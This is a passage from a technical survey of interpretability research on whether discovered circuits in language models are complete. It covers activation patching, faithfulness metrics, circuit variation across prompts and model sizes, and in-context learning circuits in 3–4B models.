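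Lieberum and colleagues did not explain how the model gathers the meaning of each answer into that answer's last token, or how the content gatherers identify the correct one. They speculated that the content gatherers match a compressed version of the question against each answer. They chose from the start not to study how the model retrieves knowledge, so the circuit begins after the model has done most of the processing needed to answer.

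More recent research suggests that models finish some of this work well before the final token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. At the line break after the last option, classifiers could already identify the position of the option the model would choose, but they could identify its letter only later, close to the answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the early signal still matched the option's position, not its letter.

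Wong and colleagues conclude that studies of the final token alone, such as Lieberum and colleagues' main analysis, may miss an early decision. This fits the role of the content gatherers, which bring information about the right answer from elsewhere to the final token. But when Wong and colleagues patched the signal at that line break, the model's answer hardly changed. The classifier may therefore have picked up something that accompanies the decision without controlling it.

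### Why patching finds only a cross-section

The 45 nodes could recover most of the performance, even though much of the circuit was missing, because Lieberum and colleagues used denoising. The clean activations they inserted already contained the results of everything the model had computed earlier in the clean run. As they point out, denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of nodes that separates the earlier part from the later part.

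Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize":

1. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron in the next layer detects the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize".

If the corrupted prompt is made of random words, restoring the neuron's clean output alone brings back "Prize", because that output already reflects the head's effect. Restoring only the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising one component at a time therefore finds only the neuron. Noising either the head or the neuron in the clean run breaks the answer, so noising finds both.

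In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream after the last layer would recover the model's performance perfectly without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer.

In GPT-2 small, a cross-section can be much smaller than a circuit. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) patched heads at the last token in the indirect object task, using outputs from a prompt in which the other name was the right answer. Patching three heads was enough to switch the model's answer more than 90% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and is still incomplete.

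Recovering performance by denoising is therefore much weaker evidence than passing Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. The 45 nodes would almost certainly fail that test, because with the earlier layers ablated, the content gatherers would have no information about the question or the answers to pass on.

### The number of subsets

Wang and colleagues' full completeness test would cover every subset of the 45 nodes, which is 2^45 or about 3.5 × 10^13 subsets. That is more than 500,000 times as many as for the 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit. At a thousand tests per second, this would take more than 1,100 years, and each test would require running a 70-billion-parameter model on many prompts. A circuit that also included the earlier nodes would have far more subsets.

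Testing every subset of components is possible for small groups. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts to see which subsets could switch the answer. The 45 nodes in Chinchilla have about two billion times as many subsets.

He and colleagues also studied models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and included a multiple-choice task for some of those with up to 3 billion. One example is enough to show that a small set of heads can switch the answer, but showing that no smaller set can do so requires ruling out every smaller set. This took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model, and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. The models in which they tested every pair had at most 165,600 pairs of heads, while Chinchilla 70B has about 13 million. Even a complete search of Chinchilla would only identify the smallest cross-section,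 because He and colleagues' test also inserts activations from another prompt.

Kramár and colleagues offer a way to check for missed nodes that takes less compute. After using gradients to find the most important nodes, they patch random subsets of the rest and calculate a statistical limit on the effect of any missed node. This would help to rule out a missed component with a large effect, but it is less useful when many nodes have small effects, since thousands of them can each fall below the limit and still have a large combined effect.

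### A wrong account of the right heads

An explanation of a circuit can also identify the right components but be wrong about what they do. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that the Correct Letter heads look for the Nth item in a list. On this account, the query encodes which item is correct, for instance the second, and each key encodes a letter's position in the list. They also wrote this account as a short program.

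If the account is right, the heads should work equally well whatever the labels are. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts and patching the heads' attention, using only the three dimensions they had found with the labels A to D. Removing the opening sentence or changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But with random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which is based on the probability of the right letter. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the Correct Letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

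This experiment allows us to distinguish missing components from a wrong account of the known ones:

| Runs to compare | What differs between them | What a gap indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The normal model, and a run with only the Correct Letter heads' full attention patched | The other components | Missing components |
| The heads' full attention, and their attention in three dimensions | The description of the same heads | A wrong or partial account |

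The problem with random letters appears in the second comparison. Adding more heads to the circuit would not fix it, and the incompleteness score would not detect it, because the score is computed by running the heads themselves, without using any explanation of them.

The account was partly right. With random letters, the queries and keys in L40 H62 still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but less strongly. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use both an item's place in the list and the identity of its letter. Nanda, a co-author, called the result "pretty messy" in a LessWrong summary and guessed that circuits are like this at every scale. One plausible reason, given in a comment under the post, is that training does not push a model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second option" if the second option is always labelled B.

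Chinchilla may also use other components when the labels are random letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct at first favoured the letters A to D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. With ordinary labels, the decisive step came at layer 24. If Chinchilla does something similar, an explanation of how it handles random letters needs both a better account of the Correct Letter heads and components that a search using only A to D could have missed.

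## Circuits found on different inputs and at different model sizes

Lieberum and colleagues searched for a circuit in Chinchilla 70B using prompts with answers labelled A to D, and the model may use other components when the labels change. A circuit can contain everything the model uses on the prompts searched and still lack parts that the model needs on other prompts for the same task. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has a different problem, because it lacks parts that the model uses even on the kind of prompt they searched. Ablation on the original prompts may reveal that kind of gap, but only new prompts can show whether the circuit lacks parts needed for them.

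A circuit found in one model may also be a poor guide to a larger one. The Pythia models are well suited to studying both questions because they differ in size but share the same public training data.

### One algorithm, changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved from the first steps of training to its end at 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that had at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks: indirect object identification, completing a range of years, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

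The heads in the circuits changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11") more likely to be predicted, lost this behaviour late in training as head 11.0 gained more of it. The model's performance stayed about the same.

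To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues looked more closely at indirect object identification in the models from 160M upwards. They classified the heads afresh at many checkpoints and measured how much of each step the known classes accounted for. For the last step, the measure was

share = direct effect of Name Mover and copy-suppression heads / direct effect of all heads

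with every effect counted by its size, whether it helped or hurt. If heads with some unknown role took over, the share would fall. It stayed above 70%. For the two earlier steps, in which S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers and Induction or Duplicate Token Heads inform the S-Inhibition Heads, the shares were generally above 50%. None of the models showed a sudden shift.

This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm is stable, but a share of 50% means that half of a step's effect comes from heads that fit no known class. The function of those heads could change completely without changing the share.

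The class names can also hide differences between models. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no Duplicate Token Heads, while circuits in some larger models do. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name. Gupta and colleagues later reported two such heads in the same model family that lower the logit difference, though the two groups may have picked different heads.

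### From a small model to a larger one

Circuits in larger models tended to have more nodes. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of nodes in its circuits was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verbs, and 0.9 for years. With so few models, the lower figures are weak evidence. Tigges and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models spreading the same role over more heads, rather than giving each head a more specialised role.

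They conclude that studying small models can sometimes help us understand larger ones. This seems right for the outline of an algorithm. Someone who knows how Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects knows what kinds of attention head to look for in Pythia-2.8B, but not which heads they are or how many there will be. Evidence that the small model's circuit is complete would not carry over, because the larger model has more heads in each role, so a search could miss more of them.

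The 80% target adds to the problem because a search can reach it without including redundant heads. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can definitively verify completeness, and that researchers rarely use Wang and colleagues' test because it is complex and takes a lot of computation.

The choice of tasks also limits the inference from small models to large ones. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Only large models can do some tasks, such as the multiple-choice questions in the Chinchilla study, so researchers have no small-model circuit to start from.

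*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method for predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. It starts from importance scores for the smaller model's nodes and learns which components of the larger model correspond to them. The predicted circuits were often faithful across two model families and six tasks, but the predictions were best from Llama-3 1B to 3B and got worse for larger size gaps and for Qwen-2.5. The difference between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters is small compared with the gap between Pythia and a frontier model.

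### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands based on word frequency in Pythia's training data, and from a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, with new words for every run. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

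In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The accuracy figures are for circuits run alone.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
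| 410M | 4.4% | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In the 1.4B model, two circuits from different bands shared just over a third of their edges, and two circuits from the same band shared only slightly more. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself. On average, the circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own.

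The circuits varied but shared a common core. In models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization", in which the circuits look specialised for different words but tests of their function show no reliable sign of it.

The tests can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to use a memorised table. They first confirmed by ablation that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In those six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the parts specific to one rule were of no use for the other.

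In a further test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with one from a prompt in another band. In models from 160M upwards, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time. This figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in the 160M model and layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the result is weak evidence about how it did so.

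The averages also don't show that circuits transferred less well from common words to rare words than the other way round. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The whole model scored at least 92.9% on every band. So the common-word circuits are incomplete, because they lack edges that matter for rare words, even if the mechanism is the same.

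Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. They may be larger because some edges too weak to pass ACDC's threshold on common words matter more for rare ones. When the researchers repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

### Scoring whole nodes inflates faithfulness

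ACDC selects edges, but researchers often test the resulting circuit by keeping whole nodes. If the circuit includes only one of a head's hundred outgoing edges, this kind of test still lets the head pass information along the 99 that ACDC rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges.

A stricter core contains only the edges that appear in all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, this core was right about 12% of the time when tested at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model, the difference was 22 points. A fragment of a circuit can therefore look almost perfectly faithful at the source level, because that test restores most of what is missing.

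Bayat Makou and colleagues say source-level scoring inflates circuit accuracy by up to 85 points, but that figure applies to the core. The full circuits in the 1.4B model already scored 88% at the edge level, so source-level scoring could add at most 12 points. The inflation is greatest for the most incomplete circuits, where an accurate score matters most.

Whole-node scoring is reasonable for the weaker claim that a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, but misleading when used to support a diagram with specific edges.

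### What a score of zero can show

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran the removal test on each circuit, corrupting only its edges. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six, the model got at most one prompt in 225 right.

If the model had a separate route that could do the whole task without using any of a circuit's edges, that route would have kept working after the circuit was removed. So on these prompts, any route that can do the task alone must share at least one edge with each circuit. This counts against a complete spare copy of the mechanism outside the circuit, like the second path in the toy model.

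But the score is a poor measure of how much of the mechanism each circuit contains, because breaking one link can disable a path even if the circuit is missing the path's other links. The score also can't help anyone choose between circuits, since two circuits that share barely a third of their edges both score 0%, as does a common-word circuit that does badly on rare words.

The near-perfect results are partly due to how the researchers measured accuracy. The model counts as right only if the target scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so chance accuracy is close to zero. Once damage pushes the target out of first place, further damage doesn't change accuracy. The target's logit would be more informative, since it could show whether the rest of the model still favoured the right word.

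The study of verbs shows another problem, which is that a low score after removal does not mean the model has lost all information about the choice. The test only compared "is" with "are", so a model with no relevant information should be right about half the time. After removal, accuracy was at most 0.89%, and being wrong that consistently takes information. The model may have followed the nearer noun, which always had the opposite number to the subject, or the corrupted signals may have pushed it towards the wrong verb.

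### One task, several mechanisms

Changing the sentence template has a larger effect than the milder change of varying how common the words are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that edge scores and circuits for individual prompts grouped by template in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks including indirect object identification. The paper concludes that the models use different circuits for different templates. But given the earlier Pythia results, different edges are not enough to show this. The circuits also need to fail when tested on each other's prompts.

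Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B transfer between variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

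| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means recalling which object is where. For example, a prompt may say that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then have the model complete a sentence about what box D holds. This task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe it. A failure can also be small, because the threshold depends only on noise, but some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

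Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. When only one direction fails, one mechanism may include the other. The distinction hardly matters for completeness, because in both cases a circuit lacks something that the model uses on the other variant. The overlap between circuits poorly predicted which pairs would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

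An obvious remedy is to search for a circuit on a mixture of prompts. Rai and colleagues tried an extreme version with Llama-3.1-8B, mixing addition and entity binding in equal parts. The circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit found on entity binding alone had 0.12 on addition. The mixture circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each task's own circuit. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% in just the addition circuit, 55% in just the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

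A circuit found on a varied set of prompts can cover more cases, but it may combine two mechanisms, and high faithfulness wouldn't reveal this. The search may also miss a mechanism that the model seldom uses, because most searches average each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that scores 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt. Leaving out the first edge would hardly lower the average faithfulness, because 95% of the prompts don't need it.

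Rai and colleagues propose calculating edge scores for each prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores, and then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping mostly separated the two variants, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than grouping the prompts at random. It also cannot find a mechanism that none of the prompts triggers.

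### Heads or neurons

How much circuits vary between prompts also depends on node size. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt's circuit contained the top 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit contained the nodes in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit the task's circuit covered.

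When the nodes were heads and MLPs, a single circuit for the task included a median of 88.6% of the nodes that the search ranked as important for a given prompt. The median fell to 3.9% when the nodes were individual MLP neurons. Some of the neurons left out may be noise, but if even a modest share are important, no short list of neurons could be complete for the whole task.

The 88.6% figure may be high largely because coarse circuits contain parts that the model needs for almost everything, which would make them consistent across prompts. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating circuits for other tasks, while for neuron circuits the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs.

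The search method also affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task, with heads and MLPs as nodes, had an average overlap of 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In Li and Subramani's preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

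### When the worse circuit gets the better score

These comparisons all rely on some score to decide which circuits are good. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness ranks circuits of equal size correctly. They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. For each pair they calculated two scores:

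1. faithfulness, measured by KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts;
2. how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on 100 other prompts, which for three of the tasks meant the same answer as the model, including its mistakes.

They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with better faithfulness did worse on the second score. The second score always used resample ablation, while the ablation for faithfulness varied.

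| Search method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss when misranked | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (a learned mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The loss is how many percentage points worse the circuit preferred for its faithfulness did on the second score. With resample ablation, the losses were small on average. Larger losses appeared when Geng and colleagues made their own candidate circuits by swapping parts of published circuits for other components. On the task of completing a range of years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs of these circuits, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

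The second score also comes from running the circuit with everything else replaced, so it is not a neutral standard. The two scores measure different things, since a tiny change in the probabilities can flip the top answer when the leading answers are close, while a large change may leave it the same. The results therefore show that two reasonable measures often disagree about which circuit is better, but not that faithfulness picks the wrong mechanism.

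Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model. A test that replaces those signals may give a higher score to the circuit that the replacements disrupt least. To check this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs, drawn from these four tasks and from ten tasks in models with known circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, and counted a success only if the same set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs.

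Small repairs often corrected the ranking. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the candidate groups of connections, typically the missing inputs to a single node. Geng and colleagues suggest that such inputs may carry information about the task, or may only keep the circuit's components working normally. They leave open whether the sources of these inputs belong in the circuit. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the sources would count as missing parts whenever the model's performance depends on them, whichever role their inputs play.

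## In-context learning in models of three to four billion parameters

Deciding which components belong in a circuit is harder when hundreds each contribute a little. Andrew Gao and William Gao faced this problem in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026), which studies how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B label sentences with invented words. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights.

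One of Gao and Gao's prompts puts the label "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. After a dozen examples, the prompt ends with "I would not go back to that place" and an arrow, and the model outputs "bar". They measure performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

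### How the model finds the label

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads in 36 layers. On this prompt, the circuit works as follows:

1. At each label, about twenty *writer heads* in the middle layers attend back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. A "bar" that follows a complaint about cold soup now carries the information "complaint" as well as its own identity.
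2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence. Two heads do about 40% of this.
3. About ninety *reader heads* in the upper layers attend from the arrow to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
4. *Copier heads* in the last six layers, together with late MLPs, turn what the readers have collected into logits.
5. About two dozen *brake heads* lower the logit of the most recent label, much like the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

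Two experiments separated the label from the stored class. Swapping the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and 86% of the effect passed through the values that attention heads in layers 21–29 copy from the label tokens. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class also shifted the answer, but this effect passed through the keys, which determine where heads attend. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class shifted the answer by only 0.08 nats.

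The readers also need a signal that there is something to retrieve. Sixteen heads in the first layers detect whether any label has appeared twice, and later heads pool this information at the final arrow, where it forms a single direction in the residual stream that Gao and Gao call the gate. When no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and retrieve nothing useful.

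The gate works by changing how much attention is left for the labels. If N labels appear in the prompt and n of them match the new sentence, a reader's attention to the matching ones is

share = n × e^L / (n × e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

L is the attention score of a matching label and S is the score of the first token, on a scale where the other labels score 0. The rest of the prompt contributes r. If two of four labels match, with L = 2, S = 4 and r = 0, the matching labels get 21% of the attention. In one reader, the gate lowered S by 3.25 relative to L, and the same drop in this example would raise the share to 78%. With constants fitted to each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads on prompts with twelve examples, but it overestimated the share for more than 90% of heads on prompts with eighteen.

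The brakes prevent a bias towards recent examples. Removing 24 of them nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, but also biased the model towards whichever label came last.

### Why so many heads take part

Removing any single reader from Qwen reduces performance by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together reduces it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers does not reduce it. In Llama, Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Yet removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. A search that keeps only components with large individual effects would miss both groups.

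Their explanation is that each head's output is too weak. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). A difference of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because one head's contribution can change from −0.2 to +0.2. In practice, 14 heads supply half of such a difference and 46 supply 80%.

This argument is based on direct contributions, which come mostly from the copiers, so it explains why many heads must write the final answer but not why about ninety readers supply them with information. The limit of 0.2 nats was also measured in a single trained model. When Gao and Gao trained a transformer with only 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task, one or two readers were enough for a margin near 10 nats.

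One experiment tested whether a few amplified readers could replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels such as "quil" and "zorp", and by 0.25 with symbol labels such as "foo" and "bar". Removing the other seventeen of the top twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50, respectively. Amplifying the three remaining readers fourfold still left it 0.46 and 0.44 below normal, and amplifying them eightfold made it worse.

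Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that the groups are large because output is weak, not because single heads lack information. They leave open why training spreads the work so widely.

### Testing the circuit for completeness

Gao and Gao tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head except the named ones at the final arrow. The model processed everything earlier in the prompt normally, so the classes were already stored at the labels. The test can therefore show whether the named heads are enough for retrieval, but not whether the list of heads that store the classes is complete.

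The first set had 67 heads. Removing other heads one at a time identified 12 more, for a total of 79. A similar search with ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", later added 110, for a final set of 189. The table shows the results when the replacement outputs come from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The distance is the absolute difference between the margin and the intact model's margin.

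| Heads kept at the final arrow | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare-word labels | Distance, symbol labels | Distance, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 | 0.89 | 1.26 |

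Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin with both kinds of label. The figures in the table work out to 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. With averages as the replacement, the percentages are 60% and 77%.

The 189 heads do better at the task than the whole model, with more than twice its margin, which is a mismatch if they are meant to explain the model. Their distance from the model is greater than that of the 79 heads, and even greater than that of a circuit with no heads. The empty circuit isn't a better explanation, since it can barely do the task, but the comparison shows that a high margin and a close match are different goals. Arad and colleagues draw the same distinction between the MIB benchmark's two scores.

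The overshoot occurs because the 189-head set omits heads that lower the margin in the intact model. When Gao and Gao removed only the omitted heads in layers 20–27, the margin rose by 0.40 nats with symbols and 0.99 with rare words. Removing those in layers 28–35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, these heads are missing parts of the circuit. Gao and Gao nevertheless call the circuit complete "within the layers where the mechanism lives", because they test only whether removing the leftover heads lowers the margin.

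The verdict also depends on leaving out layers 0–19. With the 79-head set, removing the unnamed heads in those layers worsened performance by 0.16 nats with symbols and 0.29 with rare words. With the 189-head set, the effects were 0.07 and 0.17 nats. Gao and Gao regard these heads as an encoder that supplies the circuit's input. Excluding them is reasonable for an account of retrieval, but it means the circuit does not cover everything the model does at the final arrow.

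A search of those early layers found no missing part that explained much of the loss. Of the 640 heads there, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats when removed individually, and adding the four strongest to the circuit hardly reduced the loss. Gao and Gao attribute the remaining loss to hundreds of tiny effects.

Removing several heads together can also have a much larger effect than the sum of their small individual effects. On rare-word prompts, removing the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 one at a time lowered the margin by a total of only 0.01 nats, but removing them together lowered it by 0.36. Removing some heads improves the margin when the others are intact, but not once others are gone.

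### Replacements and random controls

The choice of replacement mattered here too. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all, and all three left a negative margin. This showed that the test could not distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one. Without the random set, the result would have looked like evidence against the circuit. Gao and Gao suggest that the replacements pushed the residual stream too far from what the late layers normally receive.

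The first attempt at resampling contained a mistake. It took each prompt's replacement outputs from the next prompt in the dataset, which often had the same sentences with a different pair of labels. With invented labels, the replacements therefore still carried information about the right class. The 79 heads appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels, but after the correction they scored 0.28 nats below it.

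A random control also has limits as a test of completeness. The 79 heads clearly beat a random set, which shows that they matter for the task, but a circuit with only half of the important heads would probably beat one too.

Gao and Gao also ran a removal test on an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Removing the same 189 heads as in the base model lowered the margin by 0.61 nats with symbols and 1.00 with rare words, nearly the same as removing every head at the final arrow (0.60 and 1.00). The other heads at the final arrow therefore could not do the task alone, but some of them might still contribute when the 189 are present, as the missing brakes do in the base model.

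The final circuits for SmolLM3 and Llama have 122 and 163 heads, respectively. With symbol labels, Llama's circuit came within 0.03 nats of the intact model, a much closer match than Qwen's, but with rare words it overshot the intact model by 0.75 nats. SmolLM3's circuit overshot by 0.87 nats with symbol labels and 1.01 nats with rare words. Each of the three circuits contains between a sixth and a quarter of its model's heads.

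### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao repeated the search for readers and brakes in four Qwen3 base models, removing one head at a time from the upper half of each model. They counted a head as a reader if removing it reliably lowered the margin, and as a brake if removing it reliably raised the margin.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
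| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Largest reader's effect, as a share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Margin when word labels are swapped | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Every model had readers, brakes and a gate, so the larger ones worked without a new kind of part. The largest single reader mattered somewhat less in the 8B model than in the 0.6B model, which suggests that larger models spread retrieval more widely. But these searches tested heads separately, and the completeness tests covered only the models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

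The last row of the table covers labels that have ordinary meanings, such as "animal" and "food". Swapping these labels makes the examples contradict those meanings. In the 4B model, the margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these figures, 2.87, is the part of the margin due to the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part due to the meanings. The part due to the examples grew faster with model size, so the 8B model was better at following examples that contradicted a word's meaning.

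The part of the behavior that depends on the labels' meaning comes largely from outside the circuit. Removing all but the late MLPs made performance worse by 3.8 nats with natural labels, compared with 1.1 with symbols. Even the part that follows the examples needed more heads when the labels were ordinary words. The original named heads preserved only a quarter to a half of it, whereas the 189-head set in Qwen preserved nearly all of it. Many of the added heads had little effect on symbol prompts when removed individually.

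Gao and Gao also do not know where all of the gate signal comes from. Removing the sixteen heads that detect repeated labels eliminated only about half of the difference between prompts with and without a repeat. Their account covers only short sentences, two classes and at most twelve examples, and leaves out instructions and long tasks.

### How much of a model one prediction needs

Even a narrow labelling task involves hundreds of heads. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) asked how large a subgraph must be to approximate a model's entire next-token prediction. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words.

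Their graph is very fine, with a separate edge for what each head moves from one token to another. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges. To choose a subgraph, which they call a trace, they did the following:

1. They scored every edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of the total size of all the vectors entering the same node.
2. Starting from the last token in the last layer, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge connected to the trace, until it reached a set size.
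3. They set all the other edges to zero and compared the trace's probabilities with the model's.

The comparison used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and 1 when they do not overlap.

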